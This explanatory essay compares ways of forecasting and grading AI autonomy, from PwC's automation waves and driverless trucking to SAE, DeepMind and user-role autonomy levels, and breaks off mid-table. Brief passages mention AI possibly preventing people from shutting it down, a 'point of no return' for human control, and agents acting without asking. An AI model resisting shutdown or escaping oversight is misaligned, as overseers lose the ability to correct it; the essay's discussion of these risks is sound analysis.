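# Forecasting when AI systems will act with little human input

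## What a forecast of autonomous AI has to specify

A forecast of autonomous AI estimates when machines will do work that people do now, and will decide and act with little human help. Consultancies, economists, survey researchers and AI research groups publish such forecasts. Their dates often disagree, partly because the forecasts are about different events.

Automation means a machine doing a task that a person did before. Augmentation means a machine helping a person who still directs or completes the task. Autonomy is the extent to which a system decides and acts without a person's input while it works.

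In February 2018 the accounting and consulting firm PwC published an analysis of the jobs of more than 200,000 workers in 29 countries. It described three overlapping waves of automation, the last of which, the autonomy wave, could mature by the mid-2030s. PwC expected AI in that wave to be increasingly able to analyse data from several sources, make decisions and take physical actions "with little or no human input" (press release, *Education and retraining critical to help workers adjust*, 2018). It estimated that around 30% of existing jobs would be at high risk of automation by the mid-2030s, up from 3% in the early 2020s.

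This forecast would be hard to check in 2036. PwC gave no test for "maturity", and AI that is "increasingly" able to act alone need only be somewhat better at it than before. The 30% is more precise but also hard to check. The full study, PwC's *Will robots really steal our jobs?*, defines high risk as an estimated automation probability of 70% or more, and bases that estimate mainly on technical feasibility, meaning whether technology could do a task, regardless of cost, law and willingness to use it. If people still held every one of those jobs in 2036, PwC could reply that automation had been feasible and employers had declined it. John Hawksworth, PwC's chief economist, warned in 2018 that economic, legal, regulatory and organisational constraints might keep actual automation below the estimates. The loose date does little harm when comparing the exposure of countries, industries and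 kinds of worker, which was largely PwC's purpose, but it matters when people quote the date alone.

### Three meanings of "little human input"

"Little human input" can mean that a person rarely intervenes. In December 2021 the developer TuSimple ran a semi-truck 80 miles from Tucson to Phoenix with nobody on board and no human intervention, according to Transport Topics' *TuSimple Logs First No-Human Road Test*. But the number of interventions depends on what counts as one. When CNBC's Phil LeBeau rode for three hours in a driverless truck built by the company Aurora, the truck pulled off the highway once, for less than a minute, to reset hazard lights that had come on for no known reason. CNBC's account, reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *Autonomous trucking company Aurora looks to accelerate toward profitability*, treats the trip as uneventful. Under a stricter count, it would matter whether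 anyone helped with the lights. Aurora also has protocols for remote assistance, so an empty driver's seat does not mean that nobody is helping.

A system that rarely needs human intervention may still only do short tasks. A credit-scoring program, one of PwC's examples from the first wave, can score thousands of applications without help but spends only a moment on each. A truck that drives itself from one city to another has to cope with hours of merging traffic, roadworks and weather, and an early mistake can spoil the rest of the trip. The length of the tasks a system can do without help is therefore a separate measure from how often it needs help.

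A forecast also has to specify whether a person can still stop the system. On TuSimple's run, a vehicle followed half a mile behind the truck, ready to intervene, and several unmarked police vehicles were also present, but nobody stepped in. Forecasts about advanced AI often depend on whether people can still intervene. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, distinguishes the time until AI has taken over AI research from the time until a "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome in practice. He also reproduces an exchange from November 2026 that shows how easily people confuse the two. The forecaster Eli Lifland had written that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. One reader asked whether he meant that AI would prevent people from shutting it down. An OpenAI employee replied that some people use such phrases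 for human extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence.

Engineering scales such as the SAE levels for vehicles combine some of these distinctions into a single level. Aurora's trucking system is at Level 4, which Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US* describes as operation without human intervention within a specific domain. When the service launched in 2025, that domain was a set of highway routes between Dallas and Houston.

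### Tasks, jobs and the spread of a technology

A machine may take over one task in a job and leave the others. US rules require a truck driver who stops on a highway shoulder to set out warning triangles around the vehicle. A driverless truck can't do that, so its operators needed a federal exemption to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. They received it in 2026 despite opposition from an owner-drivers' association and truck safety groups, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. Sean Wu, who runs the shipping marketplace uShip, told CNBC that drivers also exercise judgement, serve customers and protect the load.

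In *Will autonomy usher in the future of truck freight transportation?*, the consultancy McKinsey expects the first widespread form of driverless trucking to divide each trip between people and machines. A person would drive the trailer from a warehouse to a hub beside the highway, a driverless truck would haul it to another hub, and a second person would take it through city streets to the loading dock. Staff at a control centre would monitor the fleet. Truck drivers could therefore still have a good deal of work even if a forecast that machines will drive trucks between cities proves correct.

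Adoption is the share of possible users who use a technology, or of possible tasks it is used for. By September 2026, driverless trucking was technically feasible on some Texas highways, but its adoption was close to zero. CNBC counted 20 driverless Aurora trucks that month, while the United States had about 3.5 million trucks of the heaviest class.

A first demonstration is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that a system worked once under conditions its developer chose. In 2018, PwC noted that companies were already piloting some technologies of the autonomy wave, but it expected the full effect across the economy only in the 2030s. Earlier forecasts put wide adoption of autonomous vehicles in the 2020s, but the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), produced with Boston Consulting Group, concluded that large-scale rollout would be slower than once anticipated. Economists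 plot the spread of a technology from first users to most users as a diffusion curve, and a forecast has to state which point on that curve it is dating.

### How to read the date itself

Most published dates for AI milestones are medians, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by that date. In November 2026, Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. He still gives substantial probability to later years, so an arrival in 2029 would not by itself show that he had forecast badly.

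An uncertainty range shows how far off the central figure could be. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that benchmark scores for the AI company Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the pace held, progress that used to take two years would take 16 months at the low end of the interval and under nine months at the high end, which makes a large difference to any date based on the estimate. A statistical interval also doesn't cover every source of doubt. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several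 plausible interpretations.

A conditional forecast applies only if its stated assumption is true. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, they urge companies to pause or slow down. If the companies did so, the assumption would be false and the forecast would be neither right nor wrong.

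A resolution criterion is the stated test for whether the forecast event has happened. Aurora expects to have 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of 2026, and someone with access to the fleet can count them on 31 December. It is harder to tell whether a Superhuman AI Researcher exists, because the definition depends on which of two teams a company would prefer, and companies may never face that choice.

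### "Driverless trucks by 2035", read five ways

The forecast came true in December 2021 on its loosest reading, a first trip without a driver, when TuSimple completed its run to Phoenix. The run did not lead to a lasting American service. TuSimple later closed its US operations and moved to China.

A first paid service did not begin until the spring of 2025, when Aurora started regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston. Whether a forecast counts this as the first success depends on its wording. *Aurora begins driverless commercial trucking in Texas* (The Robot Report, 2025) reports that Aurora had by then hauled more than 10,000 customer loads over four years with its system driving under supervision. A criterion that required only self-driving trucks carrying customers' freight would therefore have been met years earlier. Requiring an empty cab would have excluded the first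 driverless trip, because Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, says in FreightWaves' *Aurora goes driverless with partners Uber Freight, Hirschbach* that he rode in the back seat.

Estimates differ on when driverless trucks will become cheaper than trucks with human drivers. Goldman Sachs expects them to cost less per mile in 2028, according to Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026). It puts the current cost of a driverless truck at around $8.60 a mile, against an industry average of $2.26 with a driver, so the cost would have to fall by about three quarters in two years. The developer Bot Auto says its trucks are already cheaper, at $1.89 a mile on a 230-mile run between Houston and Dallas, but one route costed by the company that drove it is weak evidence about trucking in general. McKinsey expects the total cost of ownership to favour driverless trucks only after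 2030, as reported in Transport Topics' *McKinsey Looks Toward Tech-Driven Future for Trucking*. On Europe's shorter routes, it does not expect a clear advantage until after 2040.

Some of that spread comes from what each party counts as a cost. Bank of America compares only the cost of the driver, which is about $0.85 a mile for Aurora's service and about $1.30 for a person's wages and benefits. An automated driver could cost less than a person while the truck, with its extra sensors and backup brakes, still cost more to run.

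Half of all freight miles is a much higher threshold, and none of the projections for 2035 reaches it. McKinsey projects that driverless trucks will make up 13% of heavy trucks on US roads in that year, 11% in China and 4% in Europe. Their share of miles could be larger, because a driverless truck might run 20 hours a day, while a person must rest after 11 hours at the wheel. Assuming those hours, equal speeds and one driver per conventional truck, the 13% of US trucks would cover roughly 21% of the miles.

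The choice of denominator can change the answer even more. A study that Aurora commissioned from the consultancy Steer projects that, in an accelerated scenario, 170,000 driverless trucks will cover 33 billion miles a year by 2035, or roughly 15% of the US trucking market, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving trucks could deliver $9 billion in annual consumer savings, report finds*. The Federal Highway Administration's *Highway Statistics 2024* (2026) reports that combination trucks, such as tractor-trailers, traveled 59.4 billion miles on rural interstates in 2024. Steer's 33 billion miles would equal 56% of that, so an advocate who wanted to declare the milestone met could choose rural interstates as the test. Present use is far below Steer's projection. According to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?*, Aurora had reported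 a little over 500,000 driverless miles in total by October 2026.

None of these forecasters gives a date by which nearly all trucks will drive themselves. Even Aurora, which has every reason to be optimistic, is targeting only 30,000 trucks by 2030, under 1% of the current American fleet. McKinsey projects that 87% of heavy trucks will still have human drivers in 2035, and it expects hub-to-hub operation to be unprofitable for fleets on routes of less than 100 miles. So the same four words came true in 2021 on one reading but will probably still be false in 2035 if they mean nearly all trucks, and this gap of at least 14 years isn't due to any disagreement about the technology.

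### Four ways to produce a date

Economists and consultancies such as PwC break existing jobs into tasks and estimate how far machines could do those tasks, and by when. Survey researchers ask experts or practised forecasters when they expect a defined milestone. Other forecasters extend the trend in AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Modellers such as Lifland and colleagues estimate how much AI already speeds up AI research and calculate how soon that acceleration would lead to systems that can do the research without people.

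## Three waves: algorithms, augmentation and autonomy

PwC expected the first of its three waves, the algorithm wave, to mature in the early 2020s, the augmentation wave in the late 2020s and the autonomy wave in the mid-2030s. These dates mark when each wave affects the whole economy, so the waves overlap. In 2018 PwC described both the algorithm and augmentation waves as already under way.

### What PwC put in each wave

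The algorithm wave covers simple computation and the analysis of structured data, which is stored in fixed fields, such as a table of loan repayments. Machines take over calculations that people did by hand and tasks that consist of using basic software or searching the internet. PwC expected this wave to mainly affect finance and insurance, information and communication, and professional, scientific and technical services. More sophisticated machine-learning programs were already on sale, but PwC thought these simpler tasks would be automated first.

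PwC uses credit scoring as the example in its press release. A scoring program uses a borrower's records to compute the probability that the borrower will repay. PwC doesn't say what people still do in this wave, but its list of tasks implies that they keep the rest of their jobs, including any case that the data don't capture.

The augmentation wave covers routine tasks such as filling in forms and passing on information, including carrying it physically. Software also helps clerks and decision-makers. PwC included drones, semi-autonomous vehicles and robots that move objects around warehouses. It expected that robots in this period would generally need human help and would extend what workers could do. It also expected finance to remain heavily affected, and public administration, manufacturing, and transport and storage to follow.

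"Augmentation" is a misleading name for part of this wave. A program that fills in a form for a clerk has automated the task, and PwC's summary of the wave begins with the "automation of repeatable tasks". PwC also expected the share of clerical jobs at high risk to rise most sharply in this period. The name fits the robots and the decision support better, but PwC thought that working alongside these machines would often be a stage before they replaced some workers altogether. It also accepted that people and machines together are sometimes better than either alone.

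The autonomy wave covers physical labour, manual dexterity and solving problems that require responding to real-world events as they happen. PwC's examples are driverless vehicles and factory robots, and its list of affected industries includes construction, water, sewage and waste management, and transport and storage. PwC still expected people to work in these industries. In construction, it expected considerable employment in supervisory jobs and in jobs that need flexibility.

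### Two criteria in one sequence

The names of the last two waves suggest that PwC ordered technologies by how much work humans still do. The tasks suggest a different order, from computation to routine work to manual work. A driverless truck comes last by either criterion, since driving is physical work and the truck has no human driver. Other technologies fall into different waves depending on the criterion.

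A credit-scoring program can decide without a person. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* on the scores that SCHUFA, a private German company, produces about people's ability to pay. SCHUFA calculates the score, and a separate lender grants or refuses the loan. The lawyers Boardman and Lölfing explain in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the court looked at how lenders use the score. If lenders rely heavily on it when making or ending contracts, the agency that produces it is already engaged in automated decision-making.

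A program that scores loan applications belongs to the algorithm wave because of its task, but where lenders simply follow the score, it needs as little human input as anything in the autonomy wave. If a lender has an employee review every application, the same program becomes an aid to that employee. How much people are involved depends on how the lender uses the program, so it can't be determined in advance from a list of technologies.

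Surgical robots create the opposite problem. PwC does not assign them to a wave. Surgery takes great manual dexterity, which would put them in the autonomy wave, but most have hardly any autonomy. The surgeon controls every movement of the da Vinci system, the dominant robot in chest surgery, from a console, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*. Surgeons keep complete control of 86% of the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. Judged by human involvement, these robots belong to the augmentation wave.

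| Case | Kind of task | What a person does while the machine works | Wave by task | Wave by human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring program whose scores lenders follow | Computation | Nothing | Algorithm | Autonomy |
| Warehouse robot with human helpers | Physical work in an orderly space | Assists | Augmentation | Augmentation |
| Surgical robot guided from a console | Manual dexterity | Controls every movement | Autonomy | Augmentation |
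| Driverless truck | Physical work on open roads | Little or nothing | Autonomy | Autonomy |

PwC puts warehouse robots that move boxes in the same wave as filling in forms, so it doesn't leave all manual work until last. A warehouse is more orderly than a road, and orderliness is probably what most consistently separates the waves. PwC's descriptions go from structured data to "semi-controlled environments" to changing real-world situations.

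Some surgery already runs with little human input because the setting is orderly. *Surgery 4.0* describes laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and fixes the eye in position, then supervises while the lasers cut and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. Orthopaedic robots mill bone to a plan the surgeon has approved. These machines do delicate physical work largely by themselves, but they have to handle little that is unexpected. A forecaster who counted this as autonomous surgery could conclude that the milestone had been reached decades before a robot could handle an emergency operation.

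### Where language models and coding agents belong

PwC wrote several years before ChatGPT made language models widely known. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce its own, including answers, essays and computer code. A coding agent is a language model with access to a programmer's tools. It can read code, change it, run it, look at the errors and try again from a single instruction. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes OpenAI's latest flagship model as bringing agents closer to doing complex professional work on their own.

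PwC deserves credit for predicting that, in the augmentation wave, the need for many programming languages would fall as machines took over repeatable programming tasks, and that machines would build and redesign learning algorithms. The second prediction is an early, brief mention of AI doing AI research, which is central to many current forecasts.

However, PwC was writing about repeatable tasks, not about a program that takes a vague request, works out what software would meet it and writes that software. By June 2025 PwC's position had changed considerably. Matt Wood of PwC said that AI was driving the cost of programming to zero while engineering and business problem-solving were becoming more valuable, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

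A larger problem with PwC's sequence is that machines began to do open-ended mental work while people still did most manual work. Driverless trucks, for example, were still rare when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. PwC had estimated that professionals and senior managers would face the lowest risk of automation in all three waves, partly because their work depends on social skills, complex computation and literacy, which language models later acquired. It expected machines to take over simple mental work first, then routine work, then manual work, with open-ended mental work staying mostly with people even in the 2030s.

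PwC may still be right about professionals' jobs. It said that the nature of their work might change significantly, and that educated workers would tend to remain complementary to machines. A lawyer whose software drafts contracts still has a job. But the waves were a poor guide to which abilities machines would gain next.

Coding agents don't fit neatly into any of the waves. PwC put programming in the augmentation wave, but an agent that works for an hour without help matches the "little or no human input" of the autonomy wave, though it takes none of the physical actions that PwC also associated with that wave. PwC's later publications don't settle the matter. *AI agents can reimagine the future of work, your workforce and workers* places agents in an era of "augmented intelligence" but also credits them with "remarkable autonomy". In *生成AIの将来技術動向* ("future technology trends in generative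 AI"), PwC's Japanese consulting arm observed that most current agents followed set workflows, and it expected fully autonomous software agents by 2035, the same date as for the autonomy wave. In the next edition, *生成AIの将来技術動向 2026年* (2026), people direct groups of agents across several specialisms and keep control of quality and the final decision.

The same piece of work can involve both autonomy and augmentation. A coding agent acts autonomously while it writes code, and it augments the programmer who asked for the code and checks it. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in June 2026 that AI also helps him decide and verify, but that his value still depends on how deeply he understands the problems and the agents' solutions. If he stopped checking, his work would move from augmentation towards full automation, even though the agents would be no more capable than before.

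### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is a common explanation for why machines write essays before they fix pipes. In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this difference to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract thought is recent, so people are not especially good at it, and it only seems difficult to them.

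In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) turned this into a forecast about jobs. He estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, and storing their strengths would take about 100 terabytes, so the genome is too small to specify them. Evolution could only have shaped the brain's general design and the way it learns. He then estimates that the brain performs between 10^23 and 10^25 operations in a person's first 30 years. Leading AI systems already use more computation than that and far more data. Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms wherever people still outperform these systems.

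Evolution would have produced such algorithms only for skills that are old and very useful for survival and reproduction. Erdil therefore expects machines to take over a task sooner if the skill is recent and there is plenty of data to train on. As a rough test, he suggests comparing the best people with the typical person who has the same training. If the best are far better, evolution probably hasn't perfected the skill, and machines should master it earlier.

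Skill varies far more among research mathematicians than walking ability does among people in general. So Erdil places the abstract parts of mathematics and science early in the order of automation, along with software engineering, novels, music, digital art and much of senior management. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come later. Working in person doesn't by itself put teachers in this later group, because teaching doesn't require much dexterity.

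Erdil and PwC both expect skilled physical work to be automated late, but Erdil expects professionals' tasks to be automated before plumbers'. The spread of coding agents fits Erdil's order better, though it is weaker evidence than it seems, because language models could already write code and hold a fluent conversation when he wrote in December 2024. He calls his account speculative.

The paradox also must be adjusted to cover language models. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* points out that Moravec probably meant that reasoning needs little computation, while perception and movement need a great deal. Language models don't fit that version, because they use enormous amounts of computation to reason. Erdil's version can account for them, since it concerns how long evolution has worked on a skill, and language is fairly new. But someone in 1988 could just as easily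 have listed everyday conversation among the things that children find easy and machines find hard.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* and argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. He says that researchers instead ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Most of the remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox seems true because of how people chose the examples. This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law, but a weaker one to the narrower comparison here between professional and manual work, because people get paid for both and nobody picked them to support the paradox.

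Narayanan instead asks whether a task is closed or open. Chess is closed because it has fixed rules and the program learns at once whether it has won. Law is open because no one can give a program quick and accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. This distinction helps explain why machines can already reshape a cornea even though Erdil lists surgeons among the last to be automated. The laser works in a closed setting, while much other surgery is open.

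It explains language models less well, since they work with open-ended requests. In his early 2026 essay, Narayanan called AI reasoning that could replace human experts in open fields such as law and science "still very much unsolved". Agents have improved quickly since then, so that judgement may already need revising.

Moravec's paradox doesn't show when manual work will be automated, and it can make people too confident that robots will remain clumsy. Computer vision used to be a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines. Around 2012, object recognition improved sharply when researchers began training neural networks on graphics processors. Narayanan notes that the main ideas behind this advance already existed when Moravec's book came out. The same could happen in robotics, so the last part of PwC's autonomy wave could arrive much sooner than the paradox suggests.

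### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI ranks AI by the scope of what it can do. In July 2024 it shared five levels with its staff at a company meeting, as a spokesperson told Fortune (2024). Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the definitions:

1. Chatbots: AI that can converse.
2. Reasoners: AI that solves problems at a human level.
3. Agents: systems that can take actions.
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention.
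5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization.

At the time, OpenAI's leaders told staff that its systems were chatbots close to becoming reasoners. Unlike PwC's waves, OpenAI's levels have no dates and don't cover industries or physical labour.

Axios noted that the levels don't mention autonomy, but the fuller definitions imply it. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by The Edge Singapore, agents are systems that can spend several days taking actions for a user. An assistant that books a restaurant table in one minute would meet the short definition but not the fuller one. Definitions of the innovator level also differ. Axios lists AI that can "aid in invention", while Bloomberg describes AI that can come up with new innovations. A program that finds relevant papers for a chemist aids invention, but the chemist still comes up with the ideas. Anyone forecasting "level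 4" would need to specify which definition they are using.

The order of the levels is a prediction, and it could turn out wrong. A system might solve an open problem in mathematics in an afternoon but be unable to handle a week of errands, which would make it an innovator before it was a reliable agent. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* also objects that OpenAI presents the levels as a measure of human-level AI, when the upper ones describe superintelligence. That seems right, at least for the last level, since no single person can do the work of a whole organization.

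Reaching that level also wouldn't mean that companies had handed everything over to machines, because OpenAI's levels describe what AI would be able to do, not how much of that ability people would choose to use. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this when setting out the company's goals.

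Researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed another five levels in November 2023, with names such as "expert" and "superhuman", that rank AI by how well it performs compared with people. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, while a good coding agent might only be expert at programming, yet the calculator belongs to PwC's earliest wave.

Dates for one scheme therefore don't apply to another. A driverless truck belongs to PwC's last wave, but it doesn't reach even the first of OpenAI's levels if it can't hold a conversation. A coding agent that works for several days reaches OpenAI's third level, though it does no physical work.

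## Scales that measure how much the human still does

Unlike PwC and OpenAI, researchers who study how people work with machines grade autonomy by how a person and a machine divide a job, regardless of whether the job is clerical or physical. Their best-known early scale came from research on underwater robots. Later scales cover vehicles and AI agents.

### Ten levels for undersea machines

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Divers were reaching depths where they could no longer work safely, but nobody could yet build a robot to do such varied work alone, so the practical options were machines that still needed a human operator. In an experimental system at MIT from the same period, an operator recorded the movements for unscrewing a nut. The computer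 then repeated them, pulled on the nut after each turn to test whether it had come free, and returned control to the operator once it had.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels. In its best-known wording, the computer gives no help at level 1, lists the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only if the person asks at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

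If the operator doesn't respond, a level 5 machine does nothing, whereas a level 6 machine acts. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the machine tells the operator about the action. None of the levels depends on how hard or long the task is, so even a thermostat, which switches on the heating without asking anyone, is at level 7 or above.

### Grading four functions separately

Sheridan later helped develop a more detailed model, published in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Each function has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic, so a machine can be high on one and low on another.

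Rating analysing, deciding and acting separately distinguishes cases that PwC's waves group together. Laser eye surgery is high on acting and low on deciding, because the machine makes cuts that the surgeon has planned. A credit-scoring program is always high on analysing, and also high on deciding when lenders simply follow its score.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work. An employee who used to judge loan applications and now checks a program's judgements has to stay alert for rare mistakes, which is a different skill. The disadvantage of their model is that its four grades can't be combined into one, so it can't show whether a machine that gathers information automatically but can't act is more autonomous overall than one that acts on a person's decisions.

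### The SAE levels for vehicles

The engineering association SAE International first issued its levels of driving automation in January 2014. The April 2021 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, has six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation).

The levels concern a defined driving task, which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching and responding to the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which SAE published with the International Organization for Standardization, excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel from this task, so a person still chooses the destination even in a Level 5 car.

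At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed. At Level 2 it does both, but the driver must supervise it constantly and take over immediately if needed. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task, so the person no longer has to watch the road.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether a person or the system is responsible for the fallback, which is the response when something fails or the vehicle leaves the conditions it can handle. At Level 3, a person must be ready to drive when the system alerts them. If a Level 3 car comes upon a crash scene in a traffic jam, it signals the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they do. A Level 4 system has to reach a safe stop by itself. SAE's example is a vehicle that develops a fault in a city centre, switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help. A system that can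 pull over by itself only where there is a shoulder is still at Level 3.

Level 4 systems, unlike Level 5 systems, are limited to an operational design domain, the conditions in which their makers intended them to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of a particular neighbourhood in good weather. Level 4 therefore includes systems as different as Aurora's trucks, a taxi that serves part of a city and a car that drives itself only to find a space in a nearby car park.

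SAE's driving automation levels apply to the feature in use, not the whole vehicle, so one car might be at Level 2 on the highway and Level 4 in the car park. The level also depends on the role the designers gave the person, not on what the person actually does. Someone who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver, and the feature is still Level 1. For the same reason, a high level is not evidence that a vehicle drives well.

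SAE's description of how a driverless fleet runs still includes people or organisations that check the vehicles, send them out, deal with the police and repair them. SAE also discourages the terms "autonomous" and "self-driving".

### Separating ability from autonomy

The Google DeepMind levels of November 2023 rank AI by how well it performs compared with people. They are part of a scheme by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues that has three dimensions: performance, generality (the range of tasks the system can do) and autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that none of the performance levels requires autonomy. An AI system could outperform nearly every professional and still do nothing until someone asked it a question.

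*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the performance levels in terms of percentiles of skilled adults. A "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A general system must meet the standard across most tasks. Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players in 2016, counts as a virtuoso in a narrow domain. The general systems of around 2024 had reached only "emerging", the level below competent.

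Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale rises from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a consultant as doing substantial work but only when a person calls on it, and a collaborator as coordinating goals and tasks with the person as an equal. "Expert" is also a level on Morris and colleagues' performance scale, so "expert-level AI" could mean a system that outperforms 90% of skilled adults or one that leads the work while a person guides it.

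*Defining AI Agents* also notes that the autonomy levels correlate with the levels of generality, so the two aren't completely separate. Morris and colleagues think that greater ability makes higher autonomy possible, though they accept that people may sometimes prefer less autonomy.

### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that the developer can choose this level independently of the agent's capabilities. They name their five levels after the role left to the user.

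| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and may suggest actions | Plans the work and approves any action the agent suggests |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Can edit the plan and the results, and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Can comment, request changes and pause the agent, but may be unable to take over directly |
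| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Can choose beforehand which actions need approval, then approve or reject them |
| 5 | Observer | Plans, decides and acts alone | Can read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

The names are easy to confuse with those of Morris and colleagues, who use "consultant" for the AI, while Feng and colleagues use it for the person. OpenAI also had a product called Operator, which Feng and colleagues place at Level 2.

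Ability need not change between levels. In an imagined example, one agent has the same model, tools and computer at all five. A user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At Level 1 the user finds the reports, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request. At Level 2 the agent finds its share of the work in reading and summarising reports, while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data. The agent tells the user when an article is behind a paywall, and the user decides to skip it. At Level 3 the agent proposes a reading plan, revises it after the user's comments and checks its references with the user. At Level 4 it shows its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It asks for passwords where it needs them, skips other articles it can't open, and asks the user to confirm the report's format. At Level 5 it works around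 every obstacle and delivers a finished report.

The best level depends on the task and the user. Level 1 suits work where mistakes have serious consequences or where the user wants to learn. Level 4 suits work with many small decisions, but a user who gets many requests may start approving them without reading them. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, partly because small errors can build up when nobody corrects them. They allow for exceptions, such as work in a closed simulation or with material so complex that a person would introduce mistakes.

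They also separate autonomy from agency, which here means the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has less agency and more autonomy than an agent that has many tools but often stops for advice.

The levels are a poor measure of *human* input because the user is defined as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI. Two programs that constantly consult each other could both be at Level 2 with no person involved in their work.

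### Certificates and how to test for them

If autonomy is a design decision, an outside body can check it. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", the evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. A government institute, a non-profit such as METR or a company would then test the agent privately and issue the certificate. A new tool, such as one that alters a database, could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it.

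Such certificates would also help developers combine agents. In a group of only Level 1 agents, all of them would wait for instructions. In a group of only Level 5 agents, they might hardly communicate with one another, which would make the group hard to steer or audit.

The proposed test, an assisted evaluation, first has the agent attempt a set of tasks without help. If its success rate falls below a chosen target, testers repeat the tasks with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also offers advice, and so on until the agent reaches the target. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed. For example, an agent that completes 60% of the tasks alone, 72% with approvals and 85% with advice is at Level 3 if the target is 80% and at Level 4 if the target is 70%.

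This test doesn't fit the argument about design very well. An agent might fail without help because its developer made it wait for permission or because it isn't good enough, and the test result doesn't show which. A bad agent that acts without asking anyone would also fail the first round and could receive a low level, even though a certificate ought to restrict such an agent. The testers would need to record how the agent behaves when it fails as well as how much help it needs to succeed.

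### One coding agent, graded twice

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout. In the first week, the agent can read the code without approval but needs approval for each command it runs. In the second week, the model and its tools are the same, but the programmer lets the agent work overnight on a separate copy of the code, reads its report in the morning and decides whether to deploy the fix.

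| Scale | Approval for each command | Overnight run |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 5: acts if the programmer approves | Level 7: acts, then reports |
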